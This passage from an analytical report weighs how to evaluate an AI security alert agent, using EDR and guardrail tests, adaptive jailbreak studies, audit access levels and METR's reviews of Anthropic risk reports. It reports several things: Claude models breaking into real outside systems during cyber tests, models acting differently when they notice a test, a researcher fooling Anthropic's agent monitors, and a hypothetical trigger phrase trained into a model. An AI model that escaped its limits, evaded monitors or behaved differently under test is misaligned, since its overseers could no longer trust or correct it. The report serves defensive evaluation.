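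Palo Alto Networks has used a stricter definition of 100%. For the two previous rounds, it claimed the highest grade on every detection, with no delays or changes of settings. Counting only the highest grades would have reduced Sophos's 100% to 96%, because it got that grade for 86 of its 90 substeps. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Forrester's Allie Mellen, who warned after the 2024 round that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using settings too aggressive for a real company, or treating a chance to learn as a competition.

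### What the academic reanalysis found

Shen and colleagues examined whether products could connect the steps of an attack or only detected them separately. They redrew the attacks of the 2022 round as graphs, linking two steps if one created a program or file that the other used. Of the 30 products, 25 had recorded enough to connect each attack from beginning to end, but many of them acted on that evidence late or never.

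In one scenario, the attacker logged in with stolen credentials, downloaded a malicious program and connected it to an outside server. Shen and colleagues judged that the attacker's intention was evident by then, but only about half the products blocked the attack at that point. Nearly all the others blocked it only when the attacker was already collecting information about the system.

Products did worst when an attack resembled ordinary work. Across nine protection tests, the share that blocked the attack ranged from 21 of 22 to 12 of 22, with 9 of 17 in the only Linux test. The 12 of 22 result came from a two-step test in which the attacker copied system data much as an administrator might. In the detection test, those steps had been part of a longer attack on the same computer. MITRE split that attack into four protection tests, and the products blocked markedly less in three of them.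 Shen and colleagues conclude that products need to detect a chain of events before their confidence is high enough to trigger a response. A product's score therefore depends partly on how much of an attack the test includes.

AhnLab's product recorded about 52% of substeps in the Carbanak and FIN7 round and 76% in the next, which suggests improvement. MITRE intends this sort of progress. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026), its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said that vendors could upgrade their products to prepare for the test and again after seeing the results, and that MITRE tried to make each test harder than the last. That helps the industry, but a buyer can't compare scores from different years or tell how much of a vendor's improvement would carry over to an attack it had not prepared for.

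### The latest rounds

MITRE (2025) published its most recent results in December 2025. One test scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff and abusing cloud accounts, and the other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 the year before. For the first time, MITRE attacked cloud systems as well as computers. It also included devices without the vendor's software, which Forrester describes as a blind spot for many products.

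MITRE planned seven protection tests but dropped the one on changes to the systems that control log-ins, because malicious actions were too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. An intruder with an administrator's access can do serious harm through actions that administrators also perform, so it isn't always clear what a product should block.

Another of the seven contained only harmless actions, so any block was a mistake. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one. This improves on a test made up only of attacks, which a product could pass by blocking everything, but it still doesn't give the buyer a false-positive rate. The alert agent judges 9,990 harmless events a day, and a short script of harmless actions cannot show whether it would wrongly flag ten of them or a hundred.

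Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 round, but MITRE does not appear to have published results by early December. Other laboratories provide some of the missing evidence. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), from the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports that 11 of 14 products passed the laboratory's 2026 test of business endpoint products. Unlike MITRE's evaluation, that test has a pass mark and so gives buyers a verdict, although a company whose needs differ from the laboratory's may disagree with where the mark is set. SE Labs, which tested the repaired Cylance product, expects to publish the first results of a new programme, PIVOT, in January 2027.

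### Test methods for guardrails

Guardrails for AI models are newer than EDR products, and two laboratories published test methods for them in 2026. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), released in March, sets out 24 attack scenarios. Some cover prompt injection, both in a user's message and in documents the model retrieves. Others cover leaks of personal data, dangerous commands in the model's output, and floods of requests meant to exhaust its computing resources. SecureIQLab installs each guardrail with the vendor's recommended default settings, because that is how most companies run them. It then attacks the guardrail with both automated scripts and human testers, repeating each case several times.

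Eight further scenarios test for false positives. They include security training material that discusses prompt injection, malicious text that a user quotes to analyse it, invoice numbers that resemble passwords, and 16-digit numbers that are not payment cards. These cases are well chosen because the company's own security team is among the staff most likely to send such material to an AI model. A guardrail that blocked every text resembling an attack would also block much of what the alert agent has to read.

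A guardrail scores 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it blocks without a useful log, 25% if it only logs, and nothing if it does neither. SecureIQLab then weights the results by risk and relevance. Averages of these scores can mislead. With equal weights, a guardrail that blocks every attack but logs none would score 75%, and so would one that blocks and logs three quarters of attacks but misses the rest entirely, yet an attacker could get past only the second. The scale also covers only threats, so a buyer should ask for the false-positive results separately.

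AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for such tests, gave 20 July 2026 as the publication date in its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) listing. No comparative scores seem to have appeared by early December. Separately, F5, a vendor of guardrails, engaged SecureIQLab to run 19,679 attack cases against F5's own product. KuppingerCole's *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the composite score as 98.36% and recommends that buyers also ask for false-positive rates and results for each category of attack. If the composite were the share of attacks stopped, about 320 would have succeeded, and it would matter a great deal whether they were unrelated or variations on one trick that an attacker could use every time.

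NSS Labs (2026) released its testing method in April. It covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, how accurately a product enforces its policies, and the security of AI agents that use tools. The lab plans to run hundreds of thousands of variations on known attacks and withholds some cases from vendors, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. It tests each product on the features its vendor documents and will not name a winner. NSS Labs promised final reports later in 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

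Keeping the cases secret matters because a known test soon loses its value. VectorCertain, for example, did not take part in MITRE's 2025 round. Early in 2026, after MITRE had published the attack scenarios, the company ran its own product against them and announced in a press release, *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks*, that it had blocked 100%. Even if every figure is right, VectorCertain had access to the scenarios before the test and scored its own results.

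### Attackers who change their method

MITRE's attack script doesn't change in response to the product, whereas an actual intruder blocked at step three would try another way to achieve the same thing. A test that runs the same attacks whatever the defence does is called static, and one in which the attacker adjusts to the defence is called adaptive. Many published defences for AI models have done very well in static tests.

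Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the papers introducing the defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

The attacks fell into four families, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, measuring how close it came to working, and using the result to improve the next attempt. The first uses the model's mathematics to work out which changes to a text will help the attack. The second trains another AI model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third builds new attempts from the most successful earlier ones. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

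No type of defence held up. Two defences add or repeat instructions to keep the model on the user's task. Attacks from a standard benchmark beat them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against another defence, which trains the model on examples of known attacks, from a reported 2% to 96%. Four defences were filters of the kind companies sell or give away as guardrails, including Google's Model Armor. Adaptive attacks got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Two more defences relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One failed every time. The other failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about the check, and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked. The best adaptive attacks beat the last three defences, one built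 on a specially tuned instruction and two on training, at least 98% of the time.

On a subset of the tasks, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time. The human result means that somebody among hundreds of people found a way through, not that each of them could have. That may still be the right measure for a product with thousands of customers, since one person who finds a way through can share it or sell it.

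Some features of the experiment favoured the attackers. The search program could see each filter's confidence score, which a vendor can hide from its customers. The researchers also gave themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They warn against using their figures to rank the defences, which they tested on different tasks. The experiments covered filters and models from 2025 or earlier. Still, a vendor that reports near-zero success for attacks on a newer guardrail has to explain why its test was better than the ones that misled the designers of these 12 defences.

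### How much a second attempt is worth

Few attackers may have such resources, but *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports a November 2026 test with a much weaker attacker. The attacker was a small, freely available language model running on one consumer graphics card, with at most ten attempts at each goal. It tried to get two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to produce 300 kinds of harmful output that they should refuse to produce.

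The study compared three defences with no defence. The first reminds the model of its safety duties after it reads the user's message. The second marks the user's text as material to process, not as instructions. The third, a layered defence, combines both and has the model review its answer before releasing it. The table gives the percentage of goals the attacker achieved with one prompt from a fixed set, and with up to ten attempts of its own.

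| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marked text | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than anything the attacker learned. In a sample of 100 goals, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the model's replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could be chance. A vendor therefore can't do much to stop these attacks by making its product's refusals less informative.

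Simple arithmetic shows why persistence pays. If each attempt had a 9.7% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

1 − (1 − 0.097)¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

The actual figure for the layered defence on Qwen was 45%, presumably because repeated attempts at the much harder goals keep failing. That is still more than four times the rate a buyer would have seen in a report of the static test.

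The static test could also have led a buyer to the wrong product. On Llama, the reminder and the marked text looked about equally good, with fixed prompts succeeding 8.0% and 7.0% of the time. But after ten attempts, the attacker beat the marked text almost twice as often as it beat the reminder. This undermines the common defence that static tests rank products correctly even though their scores may be too generous.

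The exact percentages won't carry over to the alert agent, because these models were small, well behind those inside commercial products in late 2026, and refusing to write harmful text is a different task from judging an alert. But repeated attempts would probably also make an attack on the agent more likely to succeed, since an intruder who can reword a command or rename a file once can do it ten times.

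### Whether real attackers get ten attempts

Critics of adaptive tests reply that an attacker in a laboratory can fail without consequence, whereas each failed attempt on a company's network can raise an alarm. If every failure gave the company a one-in-five chance of noticing and removing the intruder, the intruder would have only a 13% chance of lasting through nine failures to make a tenth attempt (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). On this view, a guardrail is worth buying even if an attacker could eventually beat it, because doing so takes time, money and luck. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, in that they consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers but not a complete defence.

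The reply depends on someone acting on the alarm. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes exercises in which testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency broke into two organisations that run critical infrastructure. They gained far-reaching control at both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. At the other, a failed attempt would have had few consequences for an intruder. This is a reason to test the company's staff and procedures along with the product, and it makes SecureIQLab's decision to award marks for logging look sensible.

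Attackers can also practise where their target won't see the failed attempts. The researchers who got past Cylance's antivirus chose it partly because it was easy to download, and anyone who can buy the alert agent can test attacks on their own copy until one works. A vendor can make this harder by vetting its customers or by running the agent only on its own servers, where it can watch for suspicious experiments. Attacks developed on one system also don't always work on another. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues replayed them once against Llama with the same defence. This limits what an intruder gains by practising on a different product. It also makes static tests less useful, because a fixed collection of attacks made for other systems will contain few that suit the product under test.

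Persistent attacks are also getting easier to sustain, so defences that rely on attackers giving up will need to be reassessed. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes of computing for each goal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had hardened the network and had not planted a route in for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

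### What layers add

Several defences can fail on the same attacks, which weakens the other common reply, that no sensible company relies on just one. If two guardrails each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will get past both. If the same attacks get past both, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. Buyers therefore need to know whether their products fail on the same attacks, and testing each product separately doesn't show this.

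Bayoumi and colleagues found that 73% of the goals the attacker achieved against the marked text on Qwen were also achieved against the reminder. Both defences are instructions to the model, so an attacker who can get the model to ignore one can often get it to ignore the other. Reviewing the finished answer helped more than adding a second instruction because it works differently. In the static test on Qwen, the marked text alone let through 20.3% of attacks. Adding the reminder lowered this to 18.3%, and adding the review as well lowered it to 9.7%.

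Layers also add mistakes. On 250 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, the layered defence raised wrong refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary requests would produce far fewer refusals. Most of the wrong refusals came from the added instructions, while the review accounted for only 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama.

An earlier version of their defence contained a mistake that a company could easily repeat with the alert agent. To spare harmless requests, it protected only those that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all the successful attacks. Similarly, the company's analysts cannot catch an attack that the agent closes as harmless, because they see only the events it passes to them.

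### What a pass and a fail establish

A fail is more conclusive than a pass. It proves that a particular method can beat a particular version of the product with particular settings, though it doesn't show how often this would happen. Testers should first rule out a mistake in the installation, which is why SecureIQLab lets vendors submit evidence of one and have the case retested. A fail becomes outdated when the vendor repairs the product, but the buyer should then ask whether the repair stops similar attacks or only the one in the report.

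A pass shows only that particular testers did not succeed with the time, knowledge and computing power they had. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A pass is still useful, but how useful depends on how hard the testers tried. A buyer needs to know what the testers knew about the product, how many attempts they made, whether they could change their method after a failure, and how many harmless events the product flagged at the same settings. A perfect score in one of MITRE's rounds is good evidence that a product can recognise a realistic attack, but much weaker evidence that it can stop an attacker who adapts to it.

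To test the alert agent, the company could give an outside team a copy for two weeks and let the team write the file names, commands and messages that the agent reads. Counting how many attempts the team needs before the agent closes a real attack as harmless would be more useful than a pass or fail result. If it usually takes three, the company shouldn't let the agent close such alerts alone. If it usually takes 300, the company can ask whether its analysts would notice the failed attempts before one succeeded. The claim that the agent never isolates a protected server is harder to test this way. One success by the testers would disprove it, but even after thousands of failures, the next attempt might work.

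## The case for audit with inside access

An auditor who can read the vendor's code can check the claim about protected servers more directly. The auditor would find out where the vendor keeps the list of those servers, whether every command to isolate a computer must pass a check against it, and which employees can edit the list. Outside testers might need thousands of attempts to find a gap in that check by chance, but someone reading the code may find it in an afternoon.

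Supporters of audit argue that outside testing can't verify many claims about AI security systems. It shows what a product did with the inputs the testers chose, but not how the vendor trained the product, who can change it, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

Anthropic runs software that monitors its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it expected current models to have great difficulty doing the same. A customer typing questions to Anthropic's Claude models could not have discovered the weakness or the reason it mattered less than it seemed.

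Outside tests can also miss whole parts of a company. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Someone testing the public product would have had no reason to suspect this.

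Even preparing for an outside examiner can reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the company noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR, the outside examiner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

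### Certificates for a management process

When a vendor says it has passed an audit, it often means a much narrower review than the word suggests, such as SOC 2. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its controls, such as a rule that two engineers must approve every change to the product. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also sample records from a period of several months to check whether staff followed the rules.

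This is useful evidence about who can change the alert agent, but not about whether the changes are good, because two engineers can still approve a worse model.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor performance and correct problems. An outside body can certify that it does so, usually for three years with yearly checks. But the standard doesn't limit how many attacks a security system may miss. A vendor whose agent missed 40% of attacks could be certified if the vendor followed its own procedures for measuring and handling those errors.

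The certificate still has some value, since a vendor that records its errors is more likely to fix them. A buyer can get more from it by asking to see the records, because if the vendor measured its miss rate to meet the standard, it can't plausibly claim not to know it.

### Conformity assessment under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moves the date to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

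For most high-risk uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body has to take part unless the provider has followed approved technical standards. A declaration of conformity is therefore often a vendor assurance, though one backed by legal penalties. The buyer still gets some useful information, because the provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

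The alert agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. That could change if the company used the agent to evaluate its employees' behaviour, because the list also includes monitoring workers.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is more likely to apply. From December 2027, an outside body will have to assess intrusion detection systems before vendors can sell them in the EU. However, the requirements concern weaknesses in the product itself, such as known security holes or a lack of updates, so an agent could meet them all and still dismiss alerts about real attacks as harmless.

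### How much auditors need to see

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, auditors can only send a system inputs and look at its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and watch the values it computes as it works. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

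Suppose the alert agent's developers put the phrase "scheduled drill" in all their harmless training examples, and the agent learned to close any alert that contained it. Outside testers could send a million alerts without using that phrase. An auditor with the training data could find the pattern by searching for phrases that appear only in harmless examples, then confirm it with a single test.

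Access to the weights also lets auditors calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a mistake, instead of guessing. They can give the model a little extra training to see whether it already had an ability it appeared to lack. Nobody yet knows how to read a large model's weights as an engineer reads code, so auditors with white-box access still need to test the model, but they can test it much better.

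### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of audits for companies that develop general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. They define an audit as one in which outside experts rigorously check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its products and practices meet applicable standards. This requires "deep, secure access to non-public information".

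The audit should cover the whole company, because auditors can assess what they examined correctly and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditors may study the flagship product while one customer has a version with fewer restrictions, or study a test installation whose settings differ from the real one. Parts that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. A tool that reads logs and a tool that isolates computers might each pass inspection, but an intruder who can write instructions into a log might use the two tools together to shut down the payroll server.

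Since audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues want each one to state an AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, with filters on or off, plus its written reasoning and some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
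| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and incidents, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
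| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, but they still assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. Only audits at the top two levels are meant to catch a company that lies.

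Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all these developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. One obstacle is that auditors can't rule out a secret model unless they can account for all the computing power a company uses, which is technically hard. Another is letting auditors test a model without seeing the developer's secrets or revealing their own tests. Engineers have built secure environments for this, but have tried them only on small systems that no customer uses. AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company, and the field had no accreditation scheme when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

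By the standard of Casper and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit is hardly rigorous, since most of its access to the model is black-box. Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, partly concede this by noting that some other fields would not call it an audit. Their paper also deals with a problem that access to a model can't solve, which is that auditors may know everything about that model and never hear about another one at the same company.

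Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The company with the alert agent could not sensibly pay for any of these alone. A vendor with 5,000 customers could cover a $1 million audit by charging each $200.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest public record of such work. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest of METR's reviews among the first AAL-1 audits.

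METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting safety research. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

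METR agreed about the long tasks but had doubts about the reasoning. Opus 4 writes out its thoughts as it works, and monitors can read them. METR thought the model might follow a bad aim by something like instinct, without writing it down, especially if training had put pressure on what it wrote. It therefore asked Anthropic how much of this pressure there had been. Only the company could answer, because questioning the model could not have settled it.

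METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The review also improved Anthropic's report. An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, the final version of the review listed three and nine.

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was evaluation awareness. Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would make it look safer in Anthropic's tests than it was. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. It acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

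METR was harsher about a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it.

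### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight numbered claims about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Roughly, a catastrophe would require a model to have harmful aims, to be able to act on them undetected, and to get past the company's safeguards. Anthropic argues that each of these is unlikely to some degree. It claims that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. It also claims that it has considered the right dangers and that nobody is likely to have deliberately made a model misaligned.

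The claims rest on sub-claims, which in turn rest on evidence. For instance, Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it is very unlikely to have missed severe, general misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says that each reason on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

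Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. If each of the four favours "no hidden misalignment" by 3 to 1 and they are independent, together they favour it by 81 to 1 (3⁴). But if all four assume that models behave the same whether or not they notice a test, and that assumption is false, they may provide very little evidence. Anthropic itself lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes.

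Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after a fairly light review based only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

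The internal version of the report contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As supporters of inside access would predict, the public report alone would have given readers too favourable an impression.

METR had much deeper access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. In it, METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential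 RSI in 2027*, summarises the study's central finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all these reviews, but its reasoning is evidence that it wasn't simply approving the company's work. METR repeatedly reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and once said that the company's own evidence would not have been enough to convince it. Those reasons are more useful to a buyer than the fact that METR agreed.

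Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that checking claims is the right aim yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about losing control of their models are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra says outside investigators should first produce more evidence and publish it, so that other scientists can judge it. This is a serious objection to audits of catastrophic risk, but it has less force for the alert agent, because "misses fewer than 5% of these attacks" and "cannot isolate these 40 servers" are claims precise enough for an auditor to disprove.

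### When the product runs on someone else's model

The company's vendor may know very little about the model inside its product. If the alert agent runs on Claude, the vendor sends Anthropic text and gets text back, so it has roughly the access that Casper and colleagues consider insufficient. It can show auditors its instructions to the model, its code and its logs, but not how Anthropic trained the model. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

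This buyer could learn from the METR reviews. If a model may behave differently when it notices a test, the vendor's measured miss rate might not hold in real use, so the buyer should ask how closely the test resembled ordinary work. The four break-ins are also relevant because they involved Claude models acting on computer networks during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. That is a good reason to enforce the alert agent's limits outside the model rather than rely on the model's understanding of where it is.

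But METR was asking about catastrophes. A model that poses almost no catastrophic risk can still close an alert as harmless because its search found nothing, and one of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested usually did this. Brundage and colleagues don't propose to audit companies that merely build on other firms' models, and say that such uses need their own assessments. The buyer therefore needs separate evidence about the model and the product.

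METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so buyers of products that run on other companies' models may have less evidence to rely on. For example, the report would not support trust in Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard when it runs on DeepSeek or Qwen models, as it did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

### When the system changes after the audit

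The most practical objection to audits is that they go out of date. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days later, by which time Anthropic had released newer models. Security products can change even faster. If the alert agent had a one-in-five chance of an important change each week, it would have a 7% chance of getting through a twelve-week audit without one (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

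Brundage and colleagues accept that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose checking more often what changes more quickly. Auditors might examine a company's management and security culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor settings and behaviour automatically. Each finding would also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filters in use. If one of those conditions no longer held, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had checked again.

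There are precedents for revisiting an approval after a change. An aviation company has to apply to amend its certificate if it changes its organisation so that it no longer meets the requirements. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. That exemption spares a vendor from starting again after every routine update, but it also gives the vendor a reason to describe its future changes as broadly as it can.

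The hard part is deciding which changes should cancel the certificate, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold for AI. If every new line in the agent's instructions cancels it, the vendor will either stop improving the product or stop reporting changes. If only a new model cancels it, the vendor can loosen a filter and keep the certificate. Monitoring can help by measuring the effects of changes. For example, the company could give the agent the same 500 old alerts every night and count how many verdicts change. It would first have to learn how many change on a normal night, since these agents don't always give the same verdict on the same alert. A steady result would show that the agent still handles old alerts as it did before, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can recognise this month's attacks.

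How long a finding stays valid also depends on the reason for it. METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. That reason weakens with each more capable model, and METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing at about double their earlier pace. A finding based on strong safeguards might have stayed valid through several releases.

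Much of what an audit found about the alert agent would go out of date slowly. The rule that two people must approve a change, the code that checks the list of protected servers and the vendor's habit of recording its mistakes may all stay the same for a year, but the agent's miss rate could change overnight. The company's contract could therefore require the vendor to announce any change of model, instructions or tools. After each change, the contract would also require an analyst to approve the agent's decisions to isolate computers until the agent passed a new test.

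## The case for explanation

An analyst who has to approve the alert agent's decision to isolate a computer needs a basis for judging it. If the agent reports only that the activity is 94% likely to be malicious, the analyst must either accept the figure or repeat the whole investigation. Suppose the agent adds that the computer sent large files to an unfamiliar server at 2 a.m. The analyst can look up the server, find that it belongs to the company's new backup provider, and cancel the isolation within minutes.

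Supporters of explanation argue that people catch more errors when they can see why a system reached its verdict. Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, add that analysts can use explanations to find unusual cases that a system handles badly and to adjust its thresholds. Organisations also have to account for what their systems did. If an AI agent takes the payroll server offline on payday, the head of security will have to give the board, and possibly a regulator, a fuller explanation than "the AI decided".

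Buyers say they want explanations too. *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* (Bali, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, a vendor that promotes its own AI products as explainable. In the survey, 92% said they needed to understand how a defensive AI tool makes decisions before they could trust it. Only 14% let AI act without human approval, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until explainability improved. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind their tools' outputs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% said they could see the reasoning but were still limiting AI's autonomy, perhaps because they had no way to check the reasons they were given.

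Explanations come in three main kinds. Feature scores show how much each measured property of a file or event, such as its size, contributed to the verdict. Written reasoning is the text a language model produces before giving its answer. Internal readings translate the numbers computed inside a model into terms a person can understand.

### How feature scores divide the credit

The best-known method for scoring features is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In this case the players are features and the winnings are the detector's score. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, give the formula for the credit φᵢ due to feature i:

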